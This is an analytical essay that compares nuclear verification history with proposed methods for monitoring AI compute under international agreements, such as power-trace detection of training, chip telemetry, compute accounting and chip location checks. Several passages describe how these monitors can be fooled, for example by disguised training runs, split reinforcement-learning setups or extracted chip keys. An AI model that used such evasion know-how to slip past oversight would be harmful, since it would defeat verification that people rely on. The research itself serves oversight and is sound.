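Another critic would rather destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and ASML's most advanced machines. He doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and he trusts governments more to control physical objects. He estimates that rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years. He also believes that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, so a secret project would run out of them if it couldn't get replacements. If he is right, hidden chips are a less lasting problem than hidden uranium, which stays usable for longer than any treaty lasts.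 One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that 100,000 hidden chips might give their owner a decisive advantage in a world that had dismantled its data centers, while they would give little advantage in a world full of monitored ones.

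## Telling weapons work from civilian work

Even a complete count of a rival's chips would not show how the rival uses them. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with reactors and enrichment plants, which can serve either a power program or a weapons program. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) uses two variables to explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others.

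### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell military from civilian use of the same technology. When it is low, a state can cheat inside a known facility, so its rivals need very good intelligence or inspectors on site.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspections are riskier for the host, because an inspector checking one thing also sees many others. A visit to a civilian drone factory to look for armed drones could also reveal how the country would build military drones in wartime.

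Arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart (low distinguishability) and the technology is widely used in both the military and the civilian economy (high integration). States then need inspectors but refuse to admit them. Vaynman and Volpe call this situation the "dead zone".

The study tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from open pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. By contrast,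 a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe themselves score 23 of their 29 cases as strongly supporting the theory. Only five of these are in the dead zone, and one is motor vehicles, which few governments have wanted to ban.

They rate nuclear technology low on both variables. The same plants can serve civilian and military purposes, but nuclear work is isolated from most of the economy, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviets would use inspections to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about the rest of the country's industry or its army.

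Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, although a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is slightly more hopeful about computing clusters because they are large physical installations. But he adds that one cluster may serve commercial products, research, intelligence analysis and military programs. A monitor who checked its chips and network traffic could learn how fast the country can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

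The table applies Vaynman and Volpe's criteria to both technologies. Its AI column goes beyond their article, which discusses AI only briefly.

| Criterion | Making fissile material | Large AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Physical difference | Similar plants, but inspectors can measure enrichment | Same chips and buildings |
| Separate path to military use | Yes, at the weapon design stage | Often none |
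| Different deployment | Bombs need special storage and guards | Armed forces can use a commercial data center |
| Time to convert | Days to months | Minutes, if the model is already running |
| Integration | Low | High and rising |

### Signs of bomb work

Nuclear weapons work is easier to tell from civilian nuclear work than a single low score suggests, because some steps make much more sense for a bomb than for a power station.

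A high enrichment level is the clearest example, since ordinary power reactors don't need it. But some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and so do American and British submarines, so a state that makes it can give a reason other than building a bomb.

How long fuel stays in a reactor is another clue. Plutonium-240, which builds up in the fuel over time, gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, so bomb designers prefer plutonium with less than 7 percent of it. A heavy-water power reactor normally gets about 7,000 megawatt-days of heat from a ton of fuel, but making weapon-grade plutonium requires removing the fuel after roughly 1,000. The operator would use fuel about seven times as fast, which inspectors should notice. But research reactors often discharge fuel early for other reasons. Plutonium from fuel that stays in longer can also still explode,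 as the United States showed in 1962 with a device made from reactor-grade plutonium.

Reprocessing looks suspicious when a country has no reactors that can use the plutonium as fuel, but this clue can also mislead. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, which is about 5,000 significant quantities and far more than its reactors currently use. Most of it is in Britain and France, and the IAEA has found no sign of a Japanese weapons program.

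Work on explosives and neutron sources is closest to the bomb, though it often leaves no uranium particles for inspectors to find. The explosives must squeeze a plutonium core evenly from all sides, which requires precise detonators, and the neutrons must arrive at the right moment. But mining companies also use precise detonators, and oil companies lower neutron sources into wells to study the rock.

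### CIRUS and the Indian test

India openly showed several of these signs for about a decade. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements didn't provide for inspections.

India's CIRUS reactor started up in 1960 with a heat output of 40 megawatts. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would produce 9 kg in 250 days of operation. Reactors of this kind normally irradiated their fuel for only a short time, which made the plutonium suitable for weapons. By the mid-1960s India also had a reprocessing plant. India said it needed plutonium for future breeder reactors, and it did plan to build them, although its first experimental breeder did not start up until 1985.

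In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India that using Canadian-supplied material in any nuclear explosive would force Canada to reassess its cooperation. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise. Foreign governments already knew about the reactor and the reprocessing plant, but they could not tell from either what India would do with the plutonium. Better sensors would therefore not have settled the dispute.

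### The aluminum tubes

Analysts can also mistake other work for nuclear weapons work, and one such mistake helped make the case for the 2003 Iraq war. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy about 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminum. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were rotors for uranium centrifuges, because the alloy was strong enough, the specifications were unusually strict, and Iraq had tried to hide the purchase.

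Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for a good centrifuge, but they matched those in the 81-millimeter artillery rockets that Iraq already made. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on this point in the national estimate of October 2002, but the majority kept the centrifuge explanation. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence for that explanation. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion also concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

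A clue helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying high-strength aluminum tubes for either rockets or centrifuges, so it had reason to hide the order whichever it was building. The tubes' dimensions were better evidence because rockets and centrifuges need tubes of different sizes.

### Iran's design work and Parchin

In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009. It judged that Iran had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. Much of the evidence came from documents and foreign intelligence, and concerned fast detonators, a neutron source and fitting a new payload to a missile. Iran said it had developed the detonators for civilian industry and conventional weapons.

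The sharpest dispute was over a building at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran. The IAEA had information that Iran installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 for explosive tests, possibly with uranium. After the IAEA asked for access in early 2012, satellite images showed Iran altering the building, removing soil and laying asphalt. The chamber was gone by the time Iranian staff took samples in September 2015, with the IAEA watching on camera. Laboratories found two particles of processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

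Iran said the building had stored chemicals for explosives, but the IAEA said its evidence didn't support this. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, argued that the intelligence was weak and the chamber poorly suited to the alleged tests. Photographs from an archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 appear to show the chamber, which strengthens the IAEA's case. The cleanup was suspicious, but a state would also want to hide conventional weapons work from foreign inspectors.

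### What would count as weapons work in AI

Nuclear weapons work can eventually be told apart from civilian work, because a power station needs no implosion charges. AI work may never be distinguishable in this way, because the same model can write accounting software, plan laboratory experiments and search programs for security flaws. A team that wants to repair a web browser and a team that wants to break into it would give the model much the same task. Their work differs only after the model finds a flaw, when one team reports it and the other exploits it.

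Some AI work is more specific to military use, such as training a model on classified war plans or rewarding it for breaking into simulated military networks. This is probably the nearest equivalent of Iran's detonator experiments, but it may use only a small part of the computing, and an observer would have to see the data or the tasks to recognize it.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on the easier question of whether chips are training a model, running a finished one (inference) or doing something unrelated to AI. The answer would help enforce an agreement that restricted large training runs and allowed inference, but it would not show whether the work was military or civilian.

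### Evidence from outside the building and the power meter

From outside, analysts can sometimes tell an AI data hall from an ordinary one by its cooling equipment, but they can't tell training from inference this way because both produce heat. The daily load pattern is a weak clue. Most customers sleep at night, so a load that never drops suggests work other than answering their requests as they arrive. That work could be training or bulk processing that customers were willing to wait for.

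A fast power meter could help distinguish a large training run from a system answering customers' requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. Power use falls by roughly 30 percent during each exchange. Answering customers' requests should not produce this rhythm, because the requests arrive at irregular times.

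*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It needs at least two power readings a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, so a billing meter that records a total every 15 minutes would be useless for this purpose.

The software examines five minutes of readings at a time and wrongly flags 1 percent of these periods. A day contains 288 of them, so a hall that did no large-scale training would cause about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the results over a day, which reduced false alarms to roughly one per thousand days. The software still detected 87 percent of training runs within a day when the researchers used the most effective disguise they tried. In a small experiment, training a model equally well with this disguise took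 93 percent more computing.

All the power readings came from a simulation. The researchers used published measurements to guide the training part of the simulation, but they had to design the inference part themselves and did not check it against real readings. They also warn that the software detects a regular rhythm in power use, which bulk inference or a chip's own power controls can produce too.

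### Evidence from the chips, the cloud provider and the network

The signal is stronger closer to the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, during which the current was quieter than in the calculations before it.

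Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor but gave the software examples of permitted work only. The software flags anything else, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how a cheater would behave. The recording of permitted work must be complete and contain nothing else. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, a mistake an inspector would notice. When the recording included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign that it was failing.

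A cloud provider can also read the sensors built into its chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second. This method suits a provider checking a customer, but it is less useful against the owner of the hardware, who controls the software that reports the readings.

| Study | Test conditions | Result without disguise | Result with disguise |
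|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center, five-minute periods | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms | 87% of the best-disguised runs detected within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 97% accuracy for training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% of the hardest cases detected, at least 98% with an added rule |
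| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip types, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy for training against everything else | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Kimpson | One H200, 23.4 hours, one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 periods of training hidden among inference detected |

The percentages measure different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of the tests shows how well a method would work in a real data hall with thousands of chips.

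Providers also know how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how fast the servers exchange data. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a simple rule with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between servers. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above any one counts as potential training. They argue that someone disguising a training job can add activity but can't remove the computing that training needs.

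Seferis and Fist have not tested the rule on real data, and it would flag many innocent customers. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total operations. About 300 H100s would reach it in 100 days at the 40 percent efficiency assumed for the 10²⁶ run, even if they were used only to answer questions. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect only a few companies to need inspection. A foreign government would still need the provider's records, and many leading developers own their data centers.

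Network traffic inside a data center could help distinguish training from serving customers. In large-scale training, many copies of a model usually work on different data and combine their corrections after each step. With a trillion parameters and two bytes per correction, each copy has 2 terabytes to share per step. Separate copies that serve customers don't need to share corrections, and a million words of answers take up only about 6 megabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices that intercept the traffic between chips, but lists analyzing that traffic as an unsolved research problem.

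### Reinforcement learning

These methods work best when training and inference are separate, but training by reinforcement learning includes inference. The model runs inference to make many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely.

A rough calculation shows how much of the time this can take:

1. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6.
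2. A model generates its answer one token at a time, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. Assume 5 percent efficiency for generation and 40 percent for learning.
3. The chip time is then proportional to 2/0.05 = 40 for generation and 6/0.40 = 15 for learning.
4. Generation takes 40/55, or 73 percent of the total. If the developer generates four attempts for every one it learns from, the share rises to 91 percent.

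A monitor that looked at one chip for five seconds would usually see inference. Gargiulo and Kulp count a recording as training only if it contains a complete parameter update, and their tests used ordinary fine-tuning and lighter versions of it. Developers can also generate the model's attempts at training tasks in one building and update the model in another. The first building may then always look as if it is serving customers.

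Daley points out that a model can also gain new abilities without a training run if it uses more computing power on each answer. A rule about training would not cover such gains.

### One hall, day and night

Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s in one hall to serve customers for 14 hours a day and to train a new model for the other 10. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the chips do about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a night, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 nights.

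A thermal satellite would detect a hot roof at all hours. The utility's ordinary records would show a load of around 120 megawatts that barely drops at night, which is unusual for a facility serving customers but has innocent explanations. If the simulations are right, a fast meter would probably detect the rhythm of training in the power draw within the first night. It would not show how large the run was, so if an agreement permitted small training jobs, inspectors would still have to determine whether this run was one of them.

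Suppose the night's work is reinforcement learning, with three-quarters of the chips generating attempts and the rest updating the model. A random sample of 11 chips would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one that does the updating. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per sensor every 8.8 hours, sensors on those 11 chips would also raise about 30 false alarms a day. Inspectors could add sensors and respond only when several raised the alarm together, since a real run would affect thousands of chips at once.

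So inspectors with access to the hall would have a good chance of discovering that it is used for training at night. But they could not tell from the current or the traffic whether the new model was for customers or the army, and it might well be for both. The army could also use the finished model during the day, when military requests would be a small part of the ordinary traffic.

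## How often nuclear programs were detected in time

Sensors inside a data hall cannot monitor a project that nobody has found. The history of nuclear programs gives some idea of how long it takes to find such a project. Other governments nearly always learned of a nuclear program before it produced a bomb, but usually several years after it began.

The table dates each program from the decision or agreement that started it. A rival counts as knowing about a program once it had specific evidence, not just a general suspicion. Historians could place several of the dates a year or two earlier or later. North Korea has two rows because its uranium program was discovered separately.

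| Program | Began | Rival first knew | First evidence | Confirmation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 1946 | Agents in occupied Germany | Debris from the 1949 test | 3 years |
| China | 1955 | About 1960 | Reports of Soviet aid, overhead images | Sound waves and debris from the 1964 test | 5 years |
| Israel | 1957 | 1960 | An American businessman | Photographs, Israel's admission that it had a reactor | 3 years |
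| India | 1972 | 1974 | India's announcement of its test | Seismic waves | 2 years |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1977 | Soviet satellite images | American images, an official admission in 1993 | 3 years |
| Pakistan (enrichment) | 1974 | 1978 | Purchases in Europe | Intelligence on the plant at Kahuta | 4 years |
| North Korea (plutonium) | 1980 | 1982 | Satellite images | Inspectors' samples in 1992 | 2 years |
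| Iraq (calutrons) | 1982 | 1991 | Uranium on hostages' clothes | Inspectors | 9 years |
| Iran (enrichment) | 1987 | 2002 | An exile group | Inspectors' samples in 2003 | 15 years |
| Libya (centrifuges) | 1995 | 2000 | Agents in the Khan network | Seized cargo in 2003 | 5 years |
| North Korea (enrichment) | About 1998 | 2002 | Purchases, links to Pakistan | Foreign visitors in 2010 | 4 years |
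| Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | Satellite images, inspectors' samples | 6 years |

The median delay is four years. Iran's delay of 15 years is an upper limit, because American agencies may have known about the enrichment work before the exile group exposed it. People supplied the first evidence in five of the 12 rows, and satellites alone supplied it in two. Technical evidence was more useful for confirming earlier reports.

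In ten of the 11 countries, a rival knew about the program before the first bomb existed. India is the exception, because foreign governments knew about its reactor but not that it had resumed work on an explosive. Governments had about three years' notice of the Soviet bomb, four of the Chinese one and seven of the Israeli one. The analysts whose forecasts were wrong in 1949 and 1964 did know that a program existed. The Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group, says American intelligence has never accurately predicted when a hostile state would get the bomb, which is a fair criticism of those two forecasts.

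Six of the ten countries built bombs anyway. Sokolski (2018) drew on eight case histories that former officials had reviewed in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*. He found that when the United States failed to act, the reason was rarely a lack of timely intelligence. American agencies understood Pakistan's progress well, for example, but policymakers had other priorities. The White House did act on early evidence about Taiwan and South Korea, and both gave up their weapons work.

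### Dimona

Israel's reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, resulted from secret agreements with France and Norway in the late 1950s, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies. American U-2s photographed the construction site in 1958. Dino Brugioni, a CIA photo interpreter, later recalled that he and his colleagues had suspected a reactor, but the suspicion had little effect. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), the US government first learned of the project in the summer of 1960, when an official of an American company mentioned it to diplomats in Tel Aviv.

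That December, American intelligence reported that Dimona would include a plutonium plant for weapons. Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb* describes this as the first definitive American report of such a plant there. The US Intelligence Board also ordered a study of why the agencies had not recognized the project earlier. The study's recommendations, summarized in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* (2021), included more sharing of information, so different offices had probably held some of the clues without putting them together.

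American scientists visited Dimona about once a year in the 1960s and never found the underground plutonium plant. Sokolski writes that Israel repeatedly deceived them. The visits may have made American estimates worse, because later reports treated the plutonium question as unresolved until the late 1960s. In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the US embassy that Israel "either has or is about to complete" a plutonium plant, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. By then Israel had usable bombs or was close to having them.

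The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* argues that the Dimona project might never have been completed if the United States had found it soon after it began and put pressure on France and Israel. This is plausible, because Israel still depended on French help then. But President Kennedy pressed Israel from 1961 onward and obtained little more than visits to the site.

### Libya

Libya tried to buy a nuclear weapon before it tried to build one. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* cites reports that Libya approached China in 1970 and India in 1978. In the 1990s it turned to Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which sold centrifuges and the plans for a whole enrichment plant. By 2000 British intelligence believed that Libya was one of Khan's customers.

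Satellites could have found little in Libya, because much of the equipment was in crates or had not yet arrived. The CIA instead penetrated a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for the network, and a human source identified a shipment that satellites could then follow. According to OODA Loop (2004), five containers left Malaysia in August 2003, and spy satellites tracked them to Dubai. There the network relabeled the cargo "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. In October Western governments diverted the ship to Italy, where inspectors found thousands of centrifuge parts.

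On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programs. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, agrees with the CIA's director, George Tenet, that intelligence "opened the door" to those programs. But intelligence was not the only cause of Libya's decision. Salama, in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?*, points out that secret talks had been under way for nine months and that Libya had endured years of isolation.

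Tracking purchases has often worked less well than it did in Libya. Alex Bollfrass, who compared Cold War intelligence estimates in several countries' archives, writes in Good Authority that estimates were typically less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports. British and American agencies watched Khan buy equipment for Pakistan but still underestimated how fast its program was advancing.

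### Whether estimates were too high or too low

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American estimates of nuclear programs in "Misestimation" (2014). An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons and compares American estimates of each program with its actual progress. Overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports that by 2010 Montgomery had counted nine overestimates among the 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

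Montgomery and Mount tested explanations based on policy, culture, organizations and institutions, and found that all four contributed but policy mattered most. Montgomery's example was North Korea, where American warnings about uranium enrichment grew more ominous as relations worsened. But policy and intelligence can also move together because new intelligence changes the policy. The example also looked weaker after November 2010, when North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker more than a thousand centrifuges, five months after Montgomery had repeated his argument in a working paper.

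Other researchers rate American intelligence more highly. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. It counts an assessment as correct if it gave an event a chance above 50 percent and the event happened in the stated period, or gave it a chance below 50 percent and the event did not happen. The analysts were right 49 percent of the time in 1957–58, which was worse than the 58 percent that, by Miller's figures, someone would have scored by always predicting that a country would not seek the bomb. From 1960 to 1966 the analysts were right 87 percent of the time, while the same rule would have scored 64 percent.

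Miller attributes the improvement in the estimates to learning from early mistakes. The first Corona satellites flew at about the same time, but they mostly photographed countries other than the ones for which the estimates improved. Images were also of little use for judging intentions.

Bollfrass finds that British and American estimates were right more than 90 percent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. Montgomery and Mount's findings seem to contradict this because the studies count different things. Montgomery and Mount give each country one verdict and include only countries suspected of seeking the bomb. Miller and Bollfrass score individual estimates, and they also count correct judgments that a country is not seeking the bomb.

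The detection record also depends on how assessments are scored. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* describes a British assessment from 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India tested a nuclear device five years and four months later, so the assessment was literally correct, but it would have been of little help to a minister who had relied on it.

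A newer study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), suggests that false alarms remain a problem. It analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over 40 countries, on many subjects besides nuclear weapons. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, though two minutes of training helped significantly.

### Programs that nobody found

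The table includes only programs that were eventually discovered, so the true median delay could be longer than four years. For example, a program that began in 2020 and stays hidden for 20 years can't appear in such a table until 2040. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements, but any undiscovered failures would be missing from that record too.

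Some small secret nuclear activities have certainly gone undetected for years. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. It disclosed this because it was preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. A complete hidden arsenal is less likely because it would need a plant, a workforce and years of secrecy, but the table does not rule one out.

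The choice of cases also biases the table in the other direction, toward understating how often programs were detected in time, because it leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, whose weapons programs the United States caught early enough to stop.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Suppose one of 1,000 candidate sites is secret, and an indicator flags 90 percent of secret sites and 5 percent of innocent ones. A flag multiplies the odds that a site is the secret one by 0.90/0.05, or 18. After n independent indicators have all flagged the same site,

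odds = (1/999) × 18ⁿ

The last column of the table shows the results if the indicators are not independent, assuming that an innocent site that triggers one indicator has a 50 percent chance of triggering each of the others.

| Indicators that all flag the site | Chance that the secret site passes | Innocent sites that pass | Chance that a flagged site is secret | The same, if false alarms overlap |
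|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81% | 2.5 | 24% | 3% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.1 | 85% | 6% |

Three independent indicators turn a weak suspicion into a strong one, although a search that requires all three misses the secret site 27 percent of the time. Extra indicators add very little if they all respond to the same thing. For example, a data center's warm roof, large electricity bill and rows of cooling units all reflect its power use, so an ordinary cloud-computing site would trigger all three. A record of smuggled chips would be much more independent of them.

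Different indicators can also miss the same site. If three independent indicators each miss 10 percent of secret sites, all three together will miss only one site in 1,000. But an owner who hides a site from one sensor will usually try to hide it from the others, as Syria did at Al Kibar. The Defense Science Board's *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014) warns that states respond to greater transparency with more sophisticated deception.

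A human source can shorten the list of candidates. If a reliable tip cuts the 1,000 sites to ten, a single flag from the same indicator raises a site's chance of being secret to 67 percent. This is one reason satellite images became much more useful at Al Kibar after Israel obtained photographs from inside the building.

### The shorter timetable of an AI project

Dedicated bomb projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average to produce a test or a usable weapon. Of the ten launched between 1970 and the early 2010s, only three had succeeded by then, after an average of about 17 years. A rival that took four years to notice such a project could still have years left to respond. A large AI data center takes about two years to build, and every detection delay in the table is at least that long. If a hidden AI project took as long to find as these nuclear programs did, its chips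 would be running by the time a rival knew about it, and a 100-day training run could already be over.

The table probably overstates how long a large, undisguised data center would go undetected, because many of its delays include years of planning and laboratory work before there was a big building to see. American satellites spotted North Korea's reactor about two years after work began, with far fewer images than companies now sell. The longer delays for Iraq, Iran and Syria are a better guide to a disguised or underground project, though heat would make a data center harder to hide than centrifuges.

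Intelligence agencies might find the building and still misjudge the program. Bollfrass reports that they judged larger and more complex nuclear programs less accurately, and more often misjudged programs that also produced energy. A secret AI project in a country with a big civilian AI industry would be harder to judge for both reasons. Eleven countries are too few to calculate a probability of detection, and none of them could hide a bomb plant among hundreds of nearly identical civilian buildings.

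## Which nuclear monitoring lessons apply to AI

Governments can discover a hidden project sooner, but mostly by preparing before they suspect one. Researchers have proposed AI versions of several nuclear monitoring practices. A few could start now, while others depend on equipment that needs years of work.

### Building the system before the treaty

The American air-sampling network began routine operation only a few months before the first Soviet test. Governments prepared much earlier for the treaty banning all nuclear tests, paying for a worldwide sensor network even though the treaty is still not in force. Based on Baker's figures, the network's operator spends about $100 million a year on verification.

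Baker recommends that governments develop secure and affordable ways to inspect AI chips and set up a modest monitoring system that they can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear monitoring systems all followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. He argues that with such preparation, the foreseeable obstacles to monitoring AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame.

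According to MIRI's report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, physical inspections could begin immediately if the host agreed. Inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none were removed. Most other methods need years of research. One that might be ready sooner is a small secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. MIRI estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The report is dated November 2024, so a project that started then could be finishing now.

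The case for preparing early is at least as strong for AI as it was for nuclear weapons. Data centers are built so quickly that if governments waited for a treaty before developing monitoring devices, a generation of sites could open without them.

### A declaration that inspectors can contradict

North Korea's 1992 plutonium declaration was useful because inspectors could compare it with their samples and show that it was false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) applies the same idea to AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would check that the owner has described the declared work accurately and has not left out any large amount of computing. The plan has six layers, each meant to provide largely independent evidence.

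| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | The rival may not trust the chip's maker; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The analysis is unsolved; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
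| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors rerun some of the declared work and check whether it explains the power used | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

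The last three layers are available soonest. According to the paper, states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers may also be less independent than the paper suggests. If only a few loyal employees know about a secret project, whistleblower programs and interviews could both fail.

The third layer depends on "compute accounting", which is the closest equivalent to weighing uranium. In simplified form, it could work like this:

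1. The owner records what each chip did and saves copies of the model at intervals during training.
2. Inspectors choose some intervals at random. They rerun the training from one saved copy to the next on computers that both sides trust.
3. If the result matches the next saved copy, apart from small rounding differences, the record for that interval is probably true.
4. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that the verified records explain and compare them with the total available.

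A hall of 100,000 H100s provides 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 70 million chip-hours at 40 percent efficiency. Inspectors could therefore rule out a secret run of that size once they had accounted for a little over 71 percent of the hall's chip-hours. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed for an equally capable model to a third each year, inspectors would have to account for 90 percent after one year and 97 percent after two.

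Gaps in compute accounting are also harder to fill later than gaps in nuclear accounting. If inspectors return to Iran, they can still weigh the uranium they lost track of, but nobody can now measure what a chip did last year.

### Following chips from the factory

After a 1987 treaty banned intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use this example to introduce their study of 33 treaties in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

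MIRI's report recommends starting a similar chain of custody at the chip factories. Inspectors would record each new chip and later check that it was in the data center its owner had declared. They wouldn't need to check every chip. If a country declared 2 million chips but had secretly removed 30,000 of them, or 1.5 percent, a random check of 200 declared chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.985²⁰⁰).

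A server could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. If a chip had been smuggled to Beijing, a server in Singapore, about 4,500 km away, would get its reply at least 30 milliseconds after sending the message. But a smuggler who extracted the secret key could have an ordinary computer near the server reply instead, so the method needs better chip security.

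Neither check can find a chip that never appeared on the list. Some governments already check on goods after a sale. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites an American program, Blue Lantern, under which officials investigate buyers of American arms before and after shipment. But tracing millions of chips already sold would be much harder than recording new ones. This problem would shrink if production kept growing. If the world's stock doubled every year, today's chips would make up only an eighth of it in three years.

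### Satellites without inspectors

In July 1962 President Kennedy questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspections "on all subjects". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he overruled his advisers and asked whether American sensors alone could verify a ban on nuclear weapons in space. He was willing to accept an imperfect ban because the alternative was no ban.

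In the Uppsala database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with such sensors and seven that ban concealment. All 17 were in bilateral treaties. This suggests that similar clauses for AI would fit more naturally in an agreement between the United States and China than in a global treaty.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed on-site inspections, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Three months before the treaty expired, Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposed keeping its limits and verifying them by satellite:

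1. Both sides exchange data on the number, type and location of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and promise not to interfere with satellites.
2. The inspecting side chooses a missile silo and a time. The owner opens the silo door while a satellite passes overhead. Submarines in port open their hatches in the same way.
3. Each missile counts as carrying a fixed number of warheads. Alternatively, the owner uncovers the warheads for the satellite to count, which sets an upper limit because some could be decoys.

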